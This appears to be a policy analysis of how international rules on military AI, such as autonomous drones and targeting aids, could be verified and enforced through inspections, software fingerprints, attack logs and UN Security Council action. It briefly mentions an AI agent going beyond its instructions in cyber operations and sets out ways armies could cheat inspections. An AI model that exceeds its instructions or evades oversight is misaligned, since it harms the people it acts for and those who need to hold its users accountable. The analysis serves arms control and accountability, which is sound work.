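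When a drone hunts for tanks, either an operator watching its video or the drone's computer can choose the target. The airframe, camera and explosive are the same either way, and only the control software differs. Altmann (2024) explains in *Verification Is Possible* why this makes inspection difficult. Armies would consider it much too intrusive for a foreigner to read the software, and even if an inspector read it and found no autonomous mode, the army could load a different version afterwards.

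An army that has broken no rules may still keep its drones' code secret, because an enemy could exploit the code, just as it could exploit incident reports. The army itself may not know everything its drones can do. The Future Society, a policy research group, reports that buyers of AI-enabled weapons in Africa often can't independently check the software functions that shape targeting.

Governments are also out of practice at inspecting one another. Uppsala University (2026) counts 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026.

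### Rules on hardware, functions and use

Limits on hardware are the easiest to check. If a treaty banned all armed drones, inspectors could look for bomb bays and attachment points under the wings. Altmann thinks such a ban would be the best rule for verification, but that it is too late for one because around 40 countries already own armed drones and won't give them up soon.

A limit on what weapons can do, such as a ban on drones that choose their own targets, is much harder to check, because a software setting may be the only difference between a legal drone and an illegal one. Gubrud and Altmann's *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013) calls it "virtually impossible" to verify that a weapon's software contains no autonomous option.

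Rules on use govern what people do with military AI. They might require an officer to examine each building before approving a strike, or a ministry to test its targeting software before a war. Inspecting the software would not show how long the officer had looked at the screen. But people leave records of their work, and a ministry that had tested its software should be able to produce dated results, a budget and the names of the testers. The 2023 Political Declaration consists mostly of rules on use, so an agency monitoring it would need access to the offices that keep such records more than to weapons.

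### Declarations and inspections

The simplest method is to ask each member to declare how many armed drones it has, which of them can choose targets, and how it has tested them. A government can lie, but a false declaration gives inspectors a specific claim to disprove.

Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looks for AI equivalents of 24 tools that the IAEA uses to judge countries' nuclear programmes, and discusses three in detail. She rates a public database of news, patents, research papers and shipping records as highly feasible because independent researchers could build one without anyone's permission. She rates voluntary reporting as moderately feasible because it depends on companies' goodwill. She gives compulsory inventories of data-centre hardware a low rating because they would need a central body with the power to demand them.

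Krawec's rating for voluntary reporting applies to companies that develop advanced AI, and it is probably too generous for armed forces. A company may report more than it has to in order to look responsible or avoid legislation, but an army has less to gain from openness, and its enemies would read the report.

The IAEA's way of combining evidence can also be applied to military AI. The agency compares a state's reports with what inspectors collect, and both with outside information such as news and trade data. Suppose a country declares 400 drones and inspectors count 400 in its hangars, but customs records list 900 imported guidance cameras. The mismatch wouldn't prove a breach, but it would give inspectors good reason to ask where the other 500 cameras went.

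On-site inspection would reveal numbers, sensors and radio equipment, and would let inspectors read test records. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection of data centres and chip factories as possible now, although it is labour-intensive and can't be continuous. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that more access can often make up for immature technology, but governments are least willing to give access to military sites. They may also be reluctant to ask for it. Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a short-notice inspection of another, but none has ever done so.

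### The odds of finding a breach

Inspectors can't examine every drone, so they would have to take a sample. Suppose 5 percent of a large fleet breaks the rule, and inspectors pick 45 drones at random and recognise every breach they see. Each drone has a 0.95 chance of being compliant, so the chance of finding at least one breach is

1 − 0.95^45 ≈ 0.90

Now suppose the inspectors recognise only 30 percent of the breaches in front of them. Their chance of catching a breach with each drone is 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.015, and their overall chance falls to

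1 − 0.985^45 ≈ 0.49

Inspectors would have to examine 153 drones to restore a 90 percent chance of detection. The chance of detection is p in the compliance condition, so failing to recognize breaches weakens deterrence even when other governments are ready to punish them.

More visits help only if each one gives the inspectors a new chance of finding a violation. If so, three rounds of 45 drones each would raise the chance of detection from 49 percent to about 87 percent. But the inspectors will miss the violation every time if the army has hidden the autonomous mode in a way they don't know how to find, or if it keeps the illegal drones in a barn it never declared.

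False alarms could do as much damage as missed breaches. If the same inspectors wrongly flag 2 percent of compliant drones, they have about a 58 percent chance of making at least one false accusation in a sample of 45. That is higher than their chance of catching a real breach, so an accused government would be justified in asking for a second assessment.

Inspectors are more likely to detect cheating when it involves many devices or weapons. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests testing about one in every 1,000 of the security devices that an agreement might attach to AI chips. This would give a 63 percent chance of catching a batch of 1,000 sabotaged devices, provided the tests always revealed the sabotage. An army that needed only five illegal drones for one raid would be much less likely to be caught.

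### Software fingerprints and attack logs

A software fingerprint, or hash, is a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing a single character of the file produces a different code, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the code. Inspectors could therefore record the fingerprint of a drone's approved software without reading it, and check on later visits whether the software had changed.

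This check would catch an army that had forgotten to switch back to the approved version, but not one that reloaded it just before an inspection or rigged a drone to report the approved code while running something else. A matching fingerprint also doesn't show what the approved software does, so someone would have to establish that first. Manufacturers could make this easier. The Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design II* argues that a drone's software, including its interfaces and built-in safeguards, largely determines whether anyone can show that the drone behaves predictably.

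Altmann would rather check attacks after they happen, using a scheme that he and Gubrud proposed in 2013. When an operator orders a drone attack, the control station records the on-screen video, a view of the operator's hands, the commands, and the identities of the operator and the responsible commander. The army keeps the recording, while a "glass box", a device whose design is public, stores only the recording's digital fingerprint and the time. The station sends the fingerprint to a second glass box on the drone, and the drone's equipment also logs when the weapon fires. Inspectors collect the stored data during visits or over a secure link. Months later, when the recording no longer matters to the fighting, they can ask to see it and check that it matches the stored fingerprint.

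If the army had edited the recording, the fingerprints would differ. If the drone had attacked without an order, there would be a firing time but no earlier fingerprint from the control station. The video could also help detect breaches of rules on use, since it would show if an operator had approved a target after two seconds. A similar log could record how long an officer spent on each building listed by a targeting aid.

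Armies already routinely record their remote-controlled attacks, so Altmann expects the extra cost to be negligible. Cheating is a bigger worry. A fingerprint proves that nobody changed a recording afterwards, but the army could have staged it, with an operator pressing buttons while the drone made its own choice. It could also use unregistered drones without glass boxes. Drones that explode on impact would have to transmit their data before the attack, possibly over a link the enemy was jamming. Altmann acknowledges that researchers still need to build and test the scheme and study ways to cheat it. He also says it is unknown whether states would hand over their recordings.

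Another idea is to put a secure processor beside an AI chip to verify what the chip has done and restrict what it can do. Rivals would have to trust the processor, and each might suspect the other of building in a back door. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests using two processors, one made by each side, and locking the device if their results differ. That might be acceptable in a data centre, but few generals would want it in a drone, because a fault in the enemy's processor could disable the drone in mid-flight.

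### Data centres and the people who work on AI

Some breaches would happen in data centres, for example if an army trained a large model to plan attacks and skipped the safety tests that an agreement required. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of monitoring for projects that use thousands of AI chips for months. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. Inspectors would compare the results with what the owner had declared. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies.

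Baker and colleagues think that the technical layers could eventually work, but that states could probably get round them until engineers make substantial progress. The newest research is still at the design stage. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that would capture the traffic between a data centre and the outside world for later checking. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares the monitoring and enforcement measures in eight sets of proposals, and bases its own control scheme on moving chips into monitored facilities. All these measures, like the draft treaties' limits on computing power, would largely miss drones and targeting aids.

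The layers that rely on people could start sooner and would suit drones as well as data centres. A secret autonomous mode needs programmers to write it, testers to try it and soldiers who know how to switch it on, and any of them might talk. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but doubt their effectiveness, which depends on how many people know about a breach and how loyal those people are. In wartime, soldiers may be very loyal, and the punishment for talking may be severe.

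### The Kargu-2 in Libya

An agency could also collect satellite pictures and public information without a government's consent. Gubrud and Altmann think effective autonomous weapons would need large-scale testing, which a government would struggle to hide. But a satellite picture of a destroyed target on a test range can't show whether a person or a computer chose the target.

A UN investigation in Libya ran into the same limit. The Security Council had imposed an arms embargo on the country in 2011 and appointed a small team of experts to monitor it. In its March 2021 report, the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) traced some arms shipments in detail. In January 2020, the cargo ship *Bana* left Turkey, supposedly for Tunisia, and its tracking signal disappeared for more than two and a half days. A fuel receipt showed it had been in Tripoli. Three crew members testified that it had unloaded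 military equipment there, and photographs taken on board showed howitzers and anti-aircraft guns. Smugglers adapted to this scrutiny by halting work during the 90 minutes a day when commercial satellites were overhead in daylight, and by stacking containers to block the view.

The panel also found that Turkey had broken the embargo by transferring the Kargu-2, a small Turkish drone that dives at its target and explodes. Live Science's *AI drone may have 'hunted down' and killed soldiers in Libya* mentions remnants of one in Libya. Because the embargo restricted hardware, the panel could find a breach without knowing who or what had chosen the drone's targets.

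The report became famous for a different claim, which newspapers presented as the arrival of killer robots. It said that in 2020, as forces of the UN-backed government drove back those of the commander Khalifa Haftar, combat drones "or" autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2 had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating troops and supply convoys. It added that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator.

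The panel didn't establish that a Kargu-2 had chosen a human target by itself. The drone can fly under manual control or steer itself using image recognition, and the report gave no flight data or other technical evidence of which mode the operators had used. The report's annex on the drone was one page long. The panel also didn't say that an autonomous attack had killed anyone. The phrase "significant casualties", which some coverage quoted, refers in the report to losses among air-defence systems.

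*Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Rešlová's case study for an ICRC teaching collection, reprints an article in which two specialists interpret the report differently. Zachary Kallenborn thought it "heavily implies" that the drone, a Kargu-2, had used machine learning to find targets. Jack McDonald thought the drone could work autonomously, but said "we don't necessarily know if it was". The head of Turkey's defence industry agency denied that anyone had used it that way but acknowledged that Turkish systems had the technology. UNIDIR's *Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons* concluded that it was "impossible to say" whether the attack had crossed the threshold, partly because people disagree about where the threshold is.

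Turkey, Jordan and the United Arab Emirates either did not answer the panel's questions about arms supplies or gave little detail. The panel recorded this as a separate breach, because the Council had required states to cooperate. An agency for military AI could adopt the same rule. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could define refusal to cooperate as a violation. Proving that a government ignored a letter is much easier than proving that a drone chose its own target. But the rule only works if there is a body to request the information, and a Russian veto ended the Council's panel on North Korea in 2024.

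### Clues from the battlefield

Wreckage might have provided better evidence in Libya. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, argues that investigators should study drones during and after combat, because armies lose so many of them. A drone with no means of receiving commands in flight probably operated autonomously. Kallenborn thinks a drone without a specialised AI chip probably didn't operate autonomously, although an ordinary processor can run simple image recognition. Finding such a chip proves little, since a remotely piloted drone may also use one to steer during the last few seconds.

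Behaviour can also suggest that AI is controlling a drone, for example if the drone reacts faster than any human could, or if a swarm of hundreds changes course together when something unexpected happens. A swarm that only follows a planned route may have nothing more than satellite navigation.

Armies can make wrecked drones harder to examine by encrypting their data or building them to self-destruct. The wreckage also tends to end up with the enemy, who has a reason to tamper with it. A drone like the Kargu-2 can fly with or without an operator's control, so finding a receiver and an AI chip would not show how it was being used. Investigators would need the flight log, and even then they might learn that the link to the operator was down but not whether the operator had picked the target beforehand.

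### Tracing AI-assisted cyberattacks

A cyberattack leaves no wreckage, and investigators first have to find out which country it came from. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) distinguishes technical attribution, which traces an operation to a system under a state's control, from command attribution, which applies the test for command responsibility to the officer who authorised the system's use.

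Its example of technical attribution is NotPetya, malware that spread from Ukraine in June 2017 and damaged companies around the world. No single clue proved that Russia was responsible, but several independent clues pointed to it. The United States and its allies publicly blamed Russia eight months later, and American prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers in October 2020. AI may make such attribution harder. If an attacker can have an AI system write new malware for each operation, investigators will learn less by comparing its code with that of earlier attacks.

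AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, keep useful records. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) examines an agent called OpenClaw and finds that investigators can often trace an action back through the stored session to a user's request, a scheduled task or the agent's own reasoning. This could help show whether an officer had ordered an attack or an agent had gone beyond its instructions. But the records would normally be on the attacker's computers, so the victim would see only what the agent did to its own network unless an intelligence service had gained access to the attacker's network.

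*The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict*, from the NYU Center on International Cooperation, points out that the Council was set up to deal with identifiable actors and that its existing mechanisms struggle to assign responsibility when AI is involved. A state accused of a cyberattack carried out by an AI agent could deny that the agent was its own, or admit that it was and blame a malfunction. The second defence would be harder to disprove without the agent's records.

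### A trial that would raise confidence

The most useful demonstration would be a realistic attempt to cheat Altmann's logging scheme. Two countries could stage 300 practice attacks with one type of drone. In 30 of them, the host country's army would secretly let the computer choose the target, then do its best to hide this with staged recordings, missing glass boxes and jammed radio links. Inspectors from the other country would have to identify the 30 from the fingerprints, the recordings they requested and some of the wreckage, without reading the drone's code.

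Britain and Norway spent several years practising how inspectors could confirm that a nuclear warhead had been dismantled without learning its design, and Altmann suggests that governments test his scheme in a similar way. It would be sensible to start with allies, but they may not try hard enough to cheat, so a trial between India and Pakistan would be much more convincing.

If the inspectors found 27 of the 30 autonomous attacks and wrongly flagged only one or two of the other attacks, a ban on drones that choose their own targets would start to look enforceable, at least against states that accepted the glass boxes. The host's security officers would also have to agree that the inspectors had learned nothing an enemy could use. If the inspectors found only nine of the autonomous attacks, diplomats would do better to negotiate limits on hardware, even though such limits are unpopular.

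## What the Security Council could order and on what legal basis

A voluntary agency would have few powers left once its inspectors had found a breach, but the Security Council has many more. Under the UN Charter, it can order any of the UN's 193 members to stop using a weapon, admit inspectors or stop importing arms, whether or not that state has joined an agency or endorsed a declaration. The Charter doesn't mention AI, but the Council has given binding orders about terrorism and chemical weapons, which the Charter doesn't mention either.

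### The Council's powers in order of use

The Council would probably first try to establish what had happened. Article 34 of the Charter lets it investigate any dispute, or any situation that might cause international friction, to judge whether it is likely to endanger peace. In the case of the untested targeting aid, it could send a team to the bombed bakeries and ask the army for its test records. Article 34 belongs to Chapter VI, on the peaceful settlement of disputes, and lawyers disagree about whether a state has to let such a team in.

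The Council's power to compel states comes mainly from Chapter VII. Before using it, the Council is supposed to determine under Article 39 that there is a "threat to the peace, breach of the peace, or act of aggression". The Charter doesn't define these terms, and conduct need not be illegal to count as a threat. The Council could therefore act against a state that had broken only a non-binding commitment, or had made no commitment at all, but it would still have to explain why that state's military AI endangered international peace.

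The Council has interpreted "threat to the peace" broadly. In 1977 it decided that South Africa's acquisition of arms was such a threat, and in 2014 it said the same of the Ebola outbreak in Africa. A fleet of drones that pick their own targets, massed on a disputed border, would resemble the South African case fairly closely. A targeting aid that misidentifies bakeries as arms depots would be harder to classify as a threat to the peace, unless the strikes were driving refugees abroad or widening a war. The NYU Center on International Cooperation thinks the Council has done too little to work out what AI means for Article 39.

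Article 40 of the UN Charter lets the Council call for provisional measures, which are meant to stop a situation from getting worse without deciding who is right. The Council might tell an army to switch off its AI software until somebody had tested it. If the army refused, the Council could take the refusal into account when choosing its next step.

Article 41 covers penalties short of force. It lists cutting trade, transport, communications and diplomatic ties, but the Council has treated the list as open-ended and has also frozen bank accounts, banned officials from travelling and set up war crimes tribunals. In 1991 it used Chapter VII to make Iraq give up its chemical and biological weapons, and created its own inspectorate to supervise their destruction. This precedent suggests that the Council could make a state admit inspectors from a military AI agency even if the state had never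 joined it, although Iraq had just lost a war and was in a poor position to refuse.

If sanctions are inadequate, Article 42 allows the Council to use force. The Charter's drafters expected members to sign agreements putting troops at the Council's disposal, but none ever did. The Council instead authorises willing states to fight, as it did over Kuwait in 1990 and Libya in 2011, but governments seem unlikely to go to war over a software test.

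Article 25 of the UN Charter obliges members to carry out the Council's decisions, and Article 103 gives their Charter obligations priority over other treaties. A country that had promised targeting software to an ally would have to stop deliveries if the Council imposed an embargo. In 1992, Libya argued before the International Court of Justice that an aviation treaty entitled it to try two men suspected of bombing an airliner over Lockerbie, although the Council wanted it to hand them over. The Court declined to intervene because Libya's duty to obey the Council appeared to come first.

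Only some provisions of a resolution are binding. States are normally bound when the Council "decides" that they shall do something, but usually not when it "calls upon" or "encourages" them to do it. A resolution can be binding without citing Chapter VII. In 2013 the Council ordered Syria to give up its chemical weapons without acting under that chapter, but it reminded members in the text that Article 25 obliged them to comply.

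### The voting rule

A substantive decision needs nine votes from the Council's fifteen members and fails if any permanent member votes against it. A permanent member that dislikes a text can abstain without blocking it. In March 2026 a Russian draft on the fighting in the Middle East won only four votes, according to Yeni Şafak's *UN Security Council fails to pass Russian resolution on Middle East*. The next month a draft demanding that Iran stop attacking ships in the Strait of Hormuz won eleven votes, but China and Russia vetoed it, according to Global Issues' *Security Council* (2026).

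Permanent members can't veto procedural decisions, such as putting a subject on the agenda or inviting somebody to speak, which need only nine votes. An agency's director could therefore present a finding about a state to the Council over that state's objections, even if the state was China or the United States. Permanent members can veto stronger steps, and the major powers have maintained since 1945 that these include opening an investigation.

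The Charter does little to stop states from voting in their own cases. Article 27 requires a party to a dispute to abstain, but mainly from decisions under Chapter VI and not from those under Chapter VII. If the army with the targeting aid were Russian, Russia ought to abstain on a proposal to investigate the bakeries, but it could then lawfully veto any penalty. Even this limited duty has little practical effect. In February 2022 Russia vetoed a draft resolution on its own invasion of Ukraine, and the veto stood although Norway objected that Russia should have abstained.

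### Referral by an agency

A military AI agency's founding treaty could require it to report serious breaches to the Council. The two best-known models differ in how much discretion they give the agency. Under the IAEA's Statute, inspectors report non-compliance to the director general, who passes the report to the board of governors. If the board agrees that a state has broken the rules, it calls on the state to remedy the breach and must report the matter to all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. The Chemical Weapons Convention reserves referral for cases of "particular gravity". An AI agency that had to refer every breach would send the Council many trivial cases, such as late paperwork, while one that could choose its cases would come under pressure from members to protect their allies.

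The IAEA's board has still exercised some discretion. It declared Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 but waited until February 2006 to report the matter to the Council.

Both inspectorates have relationship agreements with the UN, which cover things like sharing information and attending each other's meetings. A new agency would want one too, but the agreement would not oblige the Council to act. In 2011 the IAEA referred Syria to the Council over a suspected secret reactor, and the Council did nothing. An agreement isn't needed to get a hearing either, since Article 35 lets any UN member bring a dispute to the Council. A referral is useful mainly because the accusation comes from a technical body after an inspection and a vote, when it would otherwise probably come from a rival government.

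The Council did act on Iran, and it followed the Charter's steps in order. In July 2006, it used Article 40 to require Iran to suspend uranium enrichment by the end of August. Iran kept enriching, and in December the Council imposed sanctions under Article 41. The Council did not expressly call Iran's programme a threat to the peace in either resolution, so members can apparently agree on sanctions while leaving the Article 39 finding vague. The sanctions came more than four years after an Iranian opposition group revealed the secret facilities.

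Suppose the state with the untested targeting aid belongs to an agency whose board, like the IAEA's, can refer breaches to the Security Council. In January inspectors ask for the test records, and the ministry sends them the manufacturer's brochure. The board, made up of 35 governments, gives the ministry 60 days to test the software or switch it off. The strikes continue, and in April the board votes 22 to 5, with 8 abstentions, to declare a breach and refer it to the Council.

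The Council puts the referral on its agenda in May. The accused state's ambassador argues that missing test records are the agency's business, and that nobody has shown that the software caused the bakery strikes. Breaking an agency's rule isn't automatically a threat to the peace, so the governments that want action base their draft on the war itself, citing 40,000 refugees who have crossed the border since the strikes began. In June eleven members vote to order the army, under Article 40, to stop using the software until inspectors have watched it being tested. Four abstain, including two permanent members that sell the state arms.

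The army refuses. In September the Council votes on an arms embargo, a travel ban on the defence minister and two generals, and a panel of experts to monitor the sanctions, like the one for Libya. If the arms suppliers abstain again and the draft gets nine votes, every UN member has to apply the sanctions, including states that never joined the agency. If either supplier vetoes the draft, the agency has only its published finding and any measures its own members choose to take. By then the army has used the software for at least eight months.

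If the state had never joined the agency, inspectors would have had no right to ask for the records in January. Another government could still have brought the matter to the Council, and the Council could have ordered the same measures, but probably with much less evidence.

### A general rule for all states

The Council can also make rules for every state without waiting for a breach. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, it used Chapter VII in resolution 1373 to require all states to criminalise the financing of terrorism and freeze terrorists' assets. In 2004, resolution 1540 required them to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from non-state groups by passing criminal laws, guarding materials and controlling exports. Both resolutions passed unanimously, and the Council set up a committee for each to monitor how states carried it out.

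An equivalent for AI might require every state, whether or not it had joined an agency, to stop armed groups from getting autonomous weapons and to control exports of the software. The Council would need to determine that a general threat to the peace exists, then pass the rule with nine votes and no veto. The permanent members might accept such a rule fairly easily, because it would not restrict their own armies.

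Requiring armies to test their own targeting software would go much further. Resolution 1540 did not restrict states' own weapons, and the Council has never used a general resolution to limit what every country's armed forces may own. The permanent members would have to accept the rule too, although each could veto any penalty for its own breach.

The main legal objection is that the Council isn't a legislature. States make international law mostly by consent, and critics read Chapter VII as granting powers to deal with particular crises. Article 26 requires the Council to draw up arms control plans and submit them to UN members, which implies that members may reject them. In the 2004 debate on Resolution 1540, India warned against giving the Council legislative functions. Pakistan, then a Council member, objected that a body of fifteen states was not representative, though it voted for the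 resolution.

Defenders of the practice reply that Article 39 doesn't limit the Council to threats tied to a particular time and place. They can also point out that most states have passed laws and submitted reports in response to both resolutions. The lawyer Stefan Talmon argued in 2005 that the Council may legislate, within limits that include proportionality. A ban on supplying autonomous weapons to armed groups would probably stay within those limits. A detailed code on software testing would be harder to justify while states are still debating the subject in other forums.

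Going through the Security Council would also be a poor way around the deadlock in the CCW talks on autonomous weapons, because Russia and the United States can block a rule in those talks and could veto one in the Council just as easily.

### An arms embargo with a panel of experts

Where a war is already under way, the Council could include AI in a sanctions regime for that country. It renews several such regimes every year. In *Resolution 2827 (2026)*, it determined that armed groups in the Central African Republic were a threat to peace in the region, cited Chapter VII, and extended the existing measures, including a travel ban and asset freezes, to July 2027. The United Nations reported that the Council also extended the mandate of the panel of experts.

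The experts' powers are limited. When the Council renewed its sanctions on the Democratic Republic of the Congo, it called on states to give its experts safe, unhindered access to people, documents and sites (United Nations, *Unanimously Adopting Resolution 2825 (2026), Security Council Extends Sanctions Regime*, 2026). Such access would be very useful to anyone investigating a targeting aid, but the Council only called for it, so a defence ministry could refuse.

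An ordinary arms embargo already covers autonomous drones, as it did the Kargu-2s in Libya. Software is harder to cover because a manufacturer can send a new version over the internet. Embargoes often cover technical assistance as well as weapons, and a careful drafter would add software updates, cloud computing and the training of operators.

Every UN member would have to apply the embargo, even against a target that had not joined an agency. The Council would need nine votes, no veto and a finding about that conflict, and it would usually have to renew the measures each year. The embargo would therefore control AI only in wars where the permanent members already agreed to impose sanctions.

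Lawyers' main complaint about these regimes is that people on the lists can lose access to their money without a trial. In 2008 the European Union's highest court annulled a European regulation as it applied to Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman on the Council's al-Qaida list, partly because he had no chance to answer the evidence against him. A general accused of approving untested software could make the same complaint. He could also say that he had relied on his engineers, which a panel without access to his files would struggle to disprove.

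### Endorsing states' own pledges

Simon Cleobury, head of arms control at the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, proposed a milder approach in *Barriers to New Arms Control Regulation on AI* (2023), a paper for RSIS. He expected a comprehensive treaty to take a long time, partly because the major military powers don't want limits on their weapons. In the meantime, each permanent member could promise never to use AI in the command, control and communications of its nuclear weapons, and the Council could endorse these promises in a resolution. It could also call on the other nuclear-armed states to make the same promise, and on all states to keep AI out of decisions to use force.

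Cleobury's model is a set of national statements from 1995 in which the permanent members gave assurances that they would not use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states that belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Council took note of the statements in resolution 984 and cited them again in resolution 1887 in 2009.

He thinks endorsement would provide "some level of legally binding commitment", but he concedes that states can ignore resolutions and that a call to act is weaker than a treaty obligation. Even that may be too hopeful, because the Council doesn't turn a promise into an order by taking note of it. A public promise can bind the government that makes it, as the International Court of Justice held in 1974 about France's statements that it would stop atmospheric nuclear tests. But this applies only if the government intended to be bound, which it can easily deny.

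The Council could endorse the promise with nine votes and no veto, without finding a threat to the peace. The endorsement could address every state but would not legally bind any of them. Agreeing on what to promise may be harder. Taken literally, a ban on AI throughout nuclear command, control and communications would rule out even software that only sorts early-warning data. The permanent members have been more willing to promise that humans will make the decision to launch. France, the United Kingdom and the United States did so in 2022, and China and the United States jointly affirmed the principle in November 2024. A resolution endorsing that narrower promise looks more achievable, though Russia could still veto it.

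As an alternative, Cleobury suggests a joint statement by the leaders of the Council's five permanent members, like their January 2022 statement on preventing nuclear war. That precedent isn't very reassuring, because Russia invaded Ukraine the following month and has made nuclear threats since.

### The Council's debates on AI

The Council has discussed AI fairly often but decided very little. The United Kingdom organised the Council's first formal meeting on the subject in July 2023, where Guterres welcomed calls for a new UN body, and the United States organised the second in December 2024. Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a briefing from a research organisation that follows the Council, also lists two informal meetings, one on hate speech and disinformation in December 2023 and one on safe and trustworthy AI in April 2025.

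The only formal text from this period was a Swiss-drafted presidential statement in October 2024, which committed the Council to consider scientific advances more systematically. Presidential statements need the agreement of all fifteen members and don't normally bind anyone.

South Korea held a high-level debate in September 2025. On 31 December, Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece pledged in a joint statement to keep following what AI means for the Council's work. The Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, notes that the four took no position on how to govern AI, and attributes the careful wording to disagreement over whether the Council should have any role.

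Some members want the Council to anticipate threats from new technology. Others prefer to leave this to the General Assembly and specialised forums, and Russia in particular has warned against pre-empting the CCW's experts. That argument is less persuasive because Russia spent much of the CCW conference in November 2026 disputing the agenda and rules.

On 24 November 2026, three days after the conference ended, the Council held an open debate on resolving conflicts in an era of rapid technological change. According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), Guterres told members that today's wars had become "proving grounds for AI-enabled targeting". He repeated his call for urgent negotiations on a binding instrument on lethal autonomous weapons and asked for a multilateral framework to manage AI risks, with "credible and independent oversight". ICRC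 president Mirjana Spoljaric argued in *ICRC president* (2026) that no weapon or technology should put fighting beyond human control.

### What the Council lacks and could adapt

Security Council Report's *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026) concludes that the Council is "not yet wired for purpose", and that divisions, particularly among the permanent members, have prevented a shared approach. It recommends setting up an informal expert group on technology, compiling the wording that members have already agreed, and using existing procedures to raise serious cyber incidents when a formal discussion proves difficult. Willing members could probably do most of this without risking a veto. The expert group couldn't order anything, but it could advise the Council on referrals that involve technical evidence such as software logs.

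The NYU Center on International Cooperation also found that the Council has no regular source of technical advice on AI. Members don't consistently consider AI when they discuss particular countries, and the Council has fallen behind the rest of the UN in using AI for its own work. The centre thinks a new AI committee would need more agreement among the permanent members than exists, so it recommends adapting existing arrangements. The Council could hold regular briefings, cover AI risks in its work on each conflict, and use its expert bodies more to monitor violations involving technology.

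The last of these is the most useful for enforcement, because panels of experts already gather evidence that can lead to sanctions. It may also be among the hardest to get. The centre expects permanent members that are developing military AI to resist regulation of it, and thinks the Council could more easily start with AI tools for conflict prevention and peacekeeping. That is probably good political advice, but tools such as early-warning software would not penalise anyone for breaking norms on military AI.

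The centre is more hopeful about the debates themselves, arguing that states help to form customary law when they keep repeating ideas such as "meaningful human control". But objections are recorded too, and Russia and the United States have been voting against texts on autonomous weapons.

### Resolution 2840

On 7 December 2026 the Council adopted resolution 2840, on protecting medical care in war. *UN Security Council adopts its first resolution about AI, drone and cyber* (Kossaify, 2026) describes it as an update of a landmark 2016 resolution. The Council adopted that earlier resolution, 2286, unanimously (Security Council Report, 2026). Denmark, which sponsored resolution 2840, said there had been more than 17,000 attacks on health care since the 2016 resolution.

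According to Xinhua's *UN Security Council adopts resolution on protection of medical care* (2026), the Council demands that all parties to armed conflicts respect hospitals, let medical staff and supplies through, and allow the evacuation of the wounded. They must not use hospitals for military purposes or disrupt care by digital means, such as deleting patients' records. A hospital that one side uses to harm the other can lose its special protection, but only on the basis of "sufficient and credible information" and after a warning has been ignored. If the targeting aid had listed a hospital instead of a bakery, an officer who had seen only the ranking would find it hard to meet that standard.

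Two passages deal with AI. In the first, the Council calls on all parties to ensure that their use of new technologies, including AI-enabled and autonomous systems, supports the protection of medical care. In the second, it affirms the principle that "control and human judgment over lethal autonomous weapon systems are needed" for armies to comply with the law of armed conflict, particularly the duties to distinguish military targets from civilians, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions before attacking.

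The sentence is notable because the Council's permanent members disagree about regulating these weapons. It does not specify how much judgment a person must exercise, or when, so an army could claim that the officer who launched the tank-hunting drone exercised enough judgment by choosing the stretch of road. Only the more general passage on AI would cover the targeting aid.

Xinhua's account of the new resolution mentions neither Chapter VII nor a finding of a threat to the peace, and the Council did not use Chapter VII for the 2016 resolution. The new resolution's passages on AI "calls on" states and "affirms" a principle, wording that suggests it created no new penalties. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, nevertheless said that the resolution's demands bind every party to an armed conflict, according to 长安街知事's *中国投赞成票，美、俄投了弃权票* (2026), a Chinese news report. He could be right even without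 Chapter VII, because many of the demands restate humanitarian law that already applies. Human Rights Watch's *UN Security Council Addresses Attacks on Health* (2026) also describes the resolution as reaffirming states' obligations.

Thirteen members voted in favour, none against, and the United States and Russia abstained. *UN condemns attacks on hospitals during conflicts and demands a halt* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by AsiaOne, quotes the American deputy ambassador's complaint that the resolution "misstates the law in several important aspects". Her Russian counterpart also said that several provisions did not reflect international law, and objected to Denmark's supply of weapons to Ukraine. Neither is reported to have singled out the sentence on autonomous weapons. Both governments had voted against the General Assembly's text on those weapons in October, so they may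 find a general principle easier to tolerate in a resolution about hospitals.

The Council said it intended to consider measures in response to attacks on medical care, including through "relevant sanctions regimes". The Associated Press explains that "measures" is the UN's word for sanctions. Denmark's ambassador, Christina Lassen, told reporters that "we would have liked to be even stronger on enforcement".

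The Council could act on that intention most easily in places such as Congo and the Central African Republic, where it already has sanctions and experts to investigate, and where people can be sanctioned for attacks on hospitals. If a commander's drone hit a clinic there, the experts could report him, and the sanctions committee could add him to the sanctions list without a new resolution, provided all fifteen members agreed. When Lassen explained why Denmark had proposed the resolution, she pointed particularly to attacks in Gaza and Ukraine, but the Council has no sanctions regime for either war.

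## How division among the major powers has affected Council enforcement

The Council has no sanctions regime for Ukraine or Gaza because Russia would veto measures against itself, and the United States would probably veto measures against Israel. North Korea, Iran and Syria are more useful cases, since the permanent members once agreed on all three and later fell out. In each, an inspectorate or a treaty relied on the Council to deal with a violator, as a military AI agency would have to. These were the main votes:

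| Date | Proposal | For | Against | Abstaining | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
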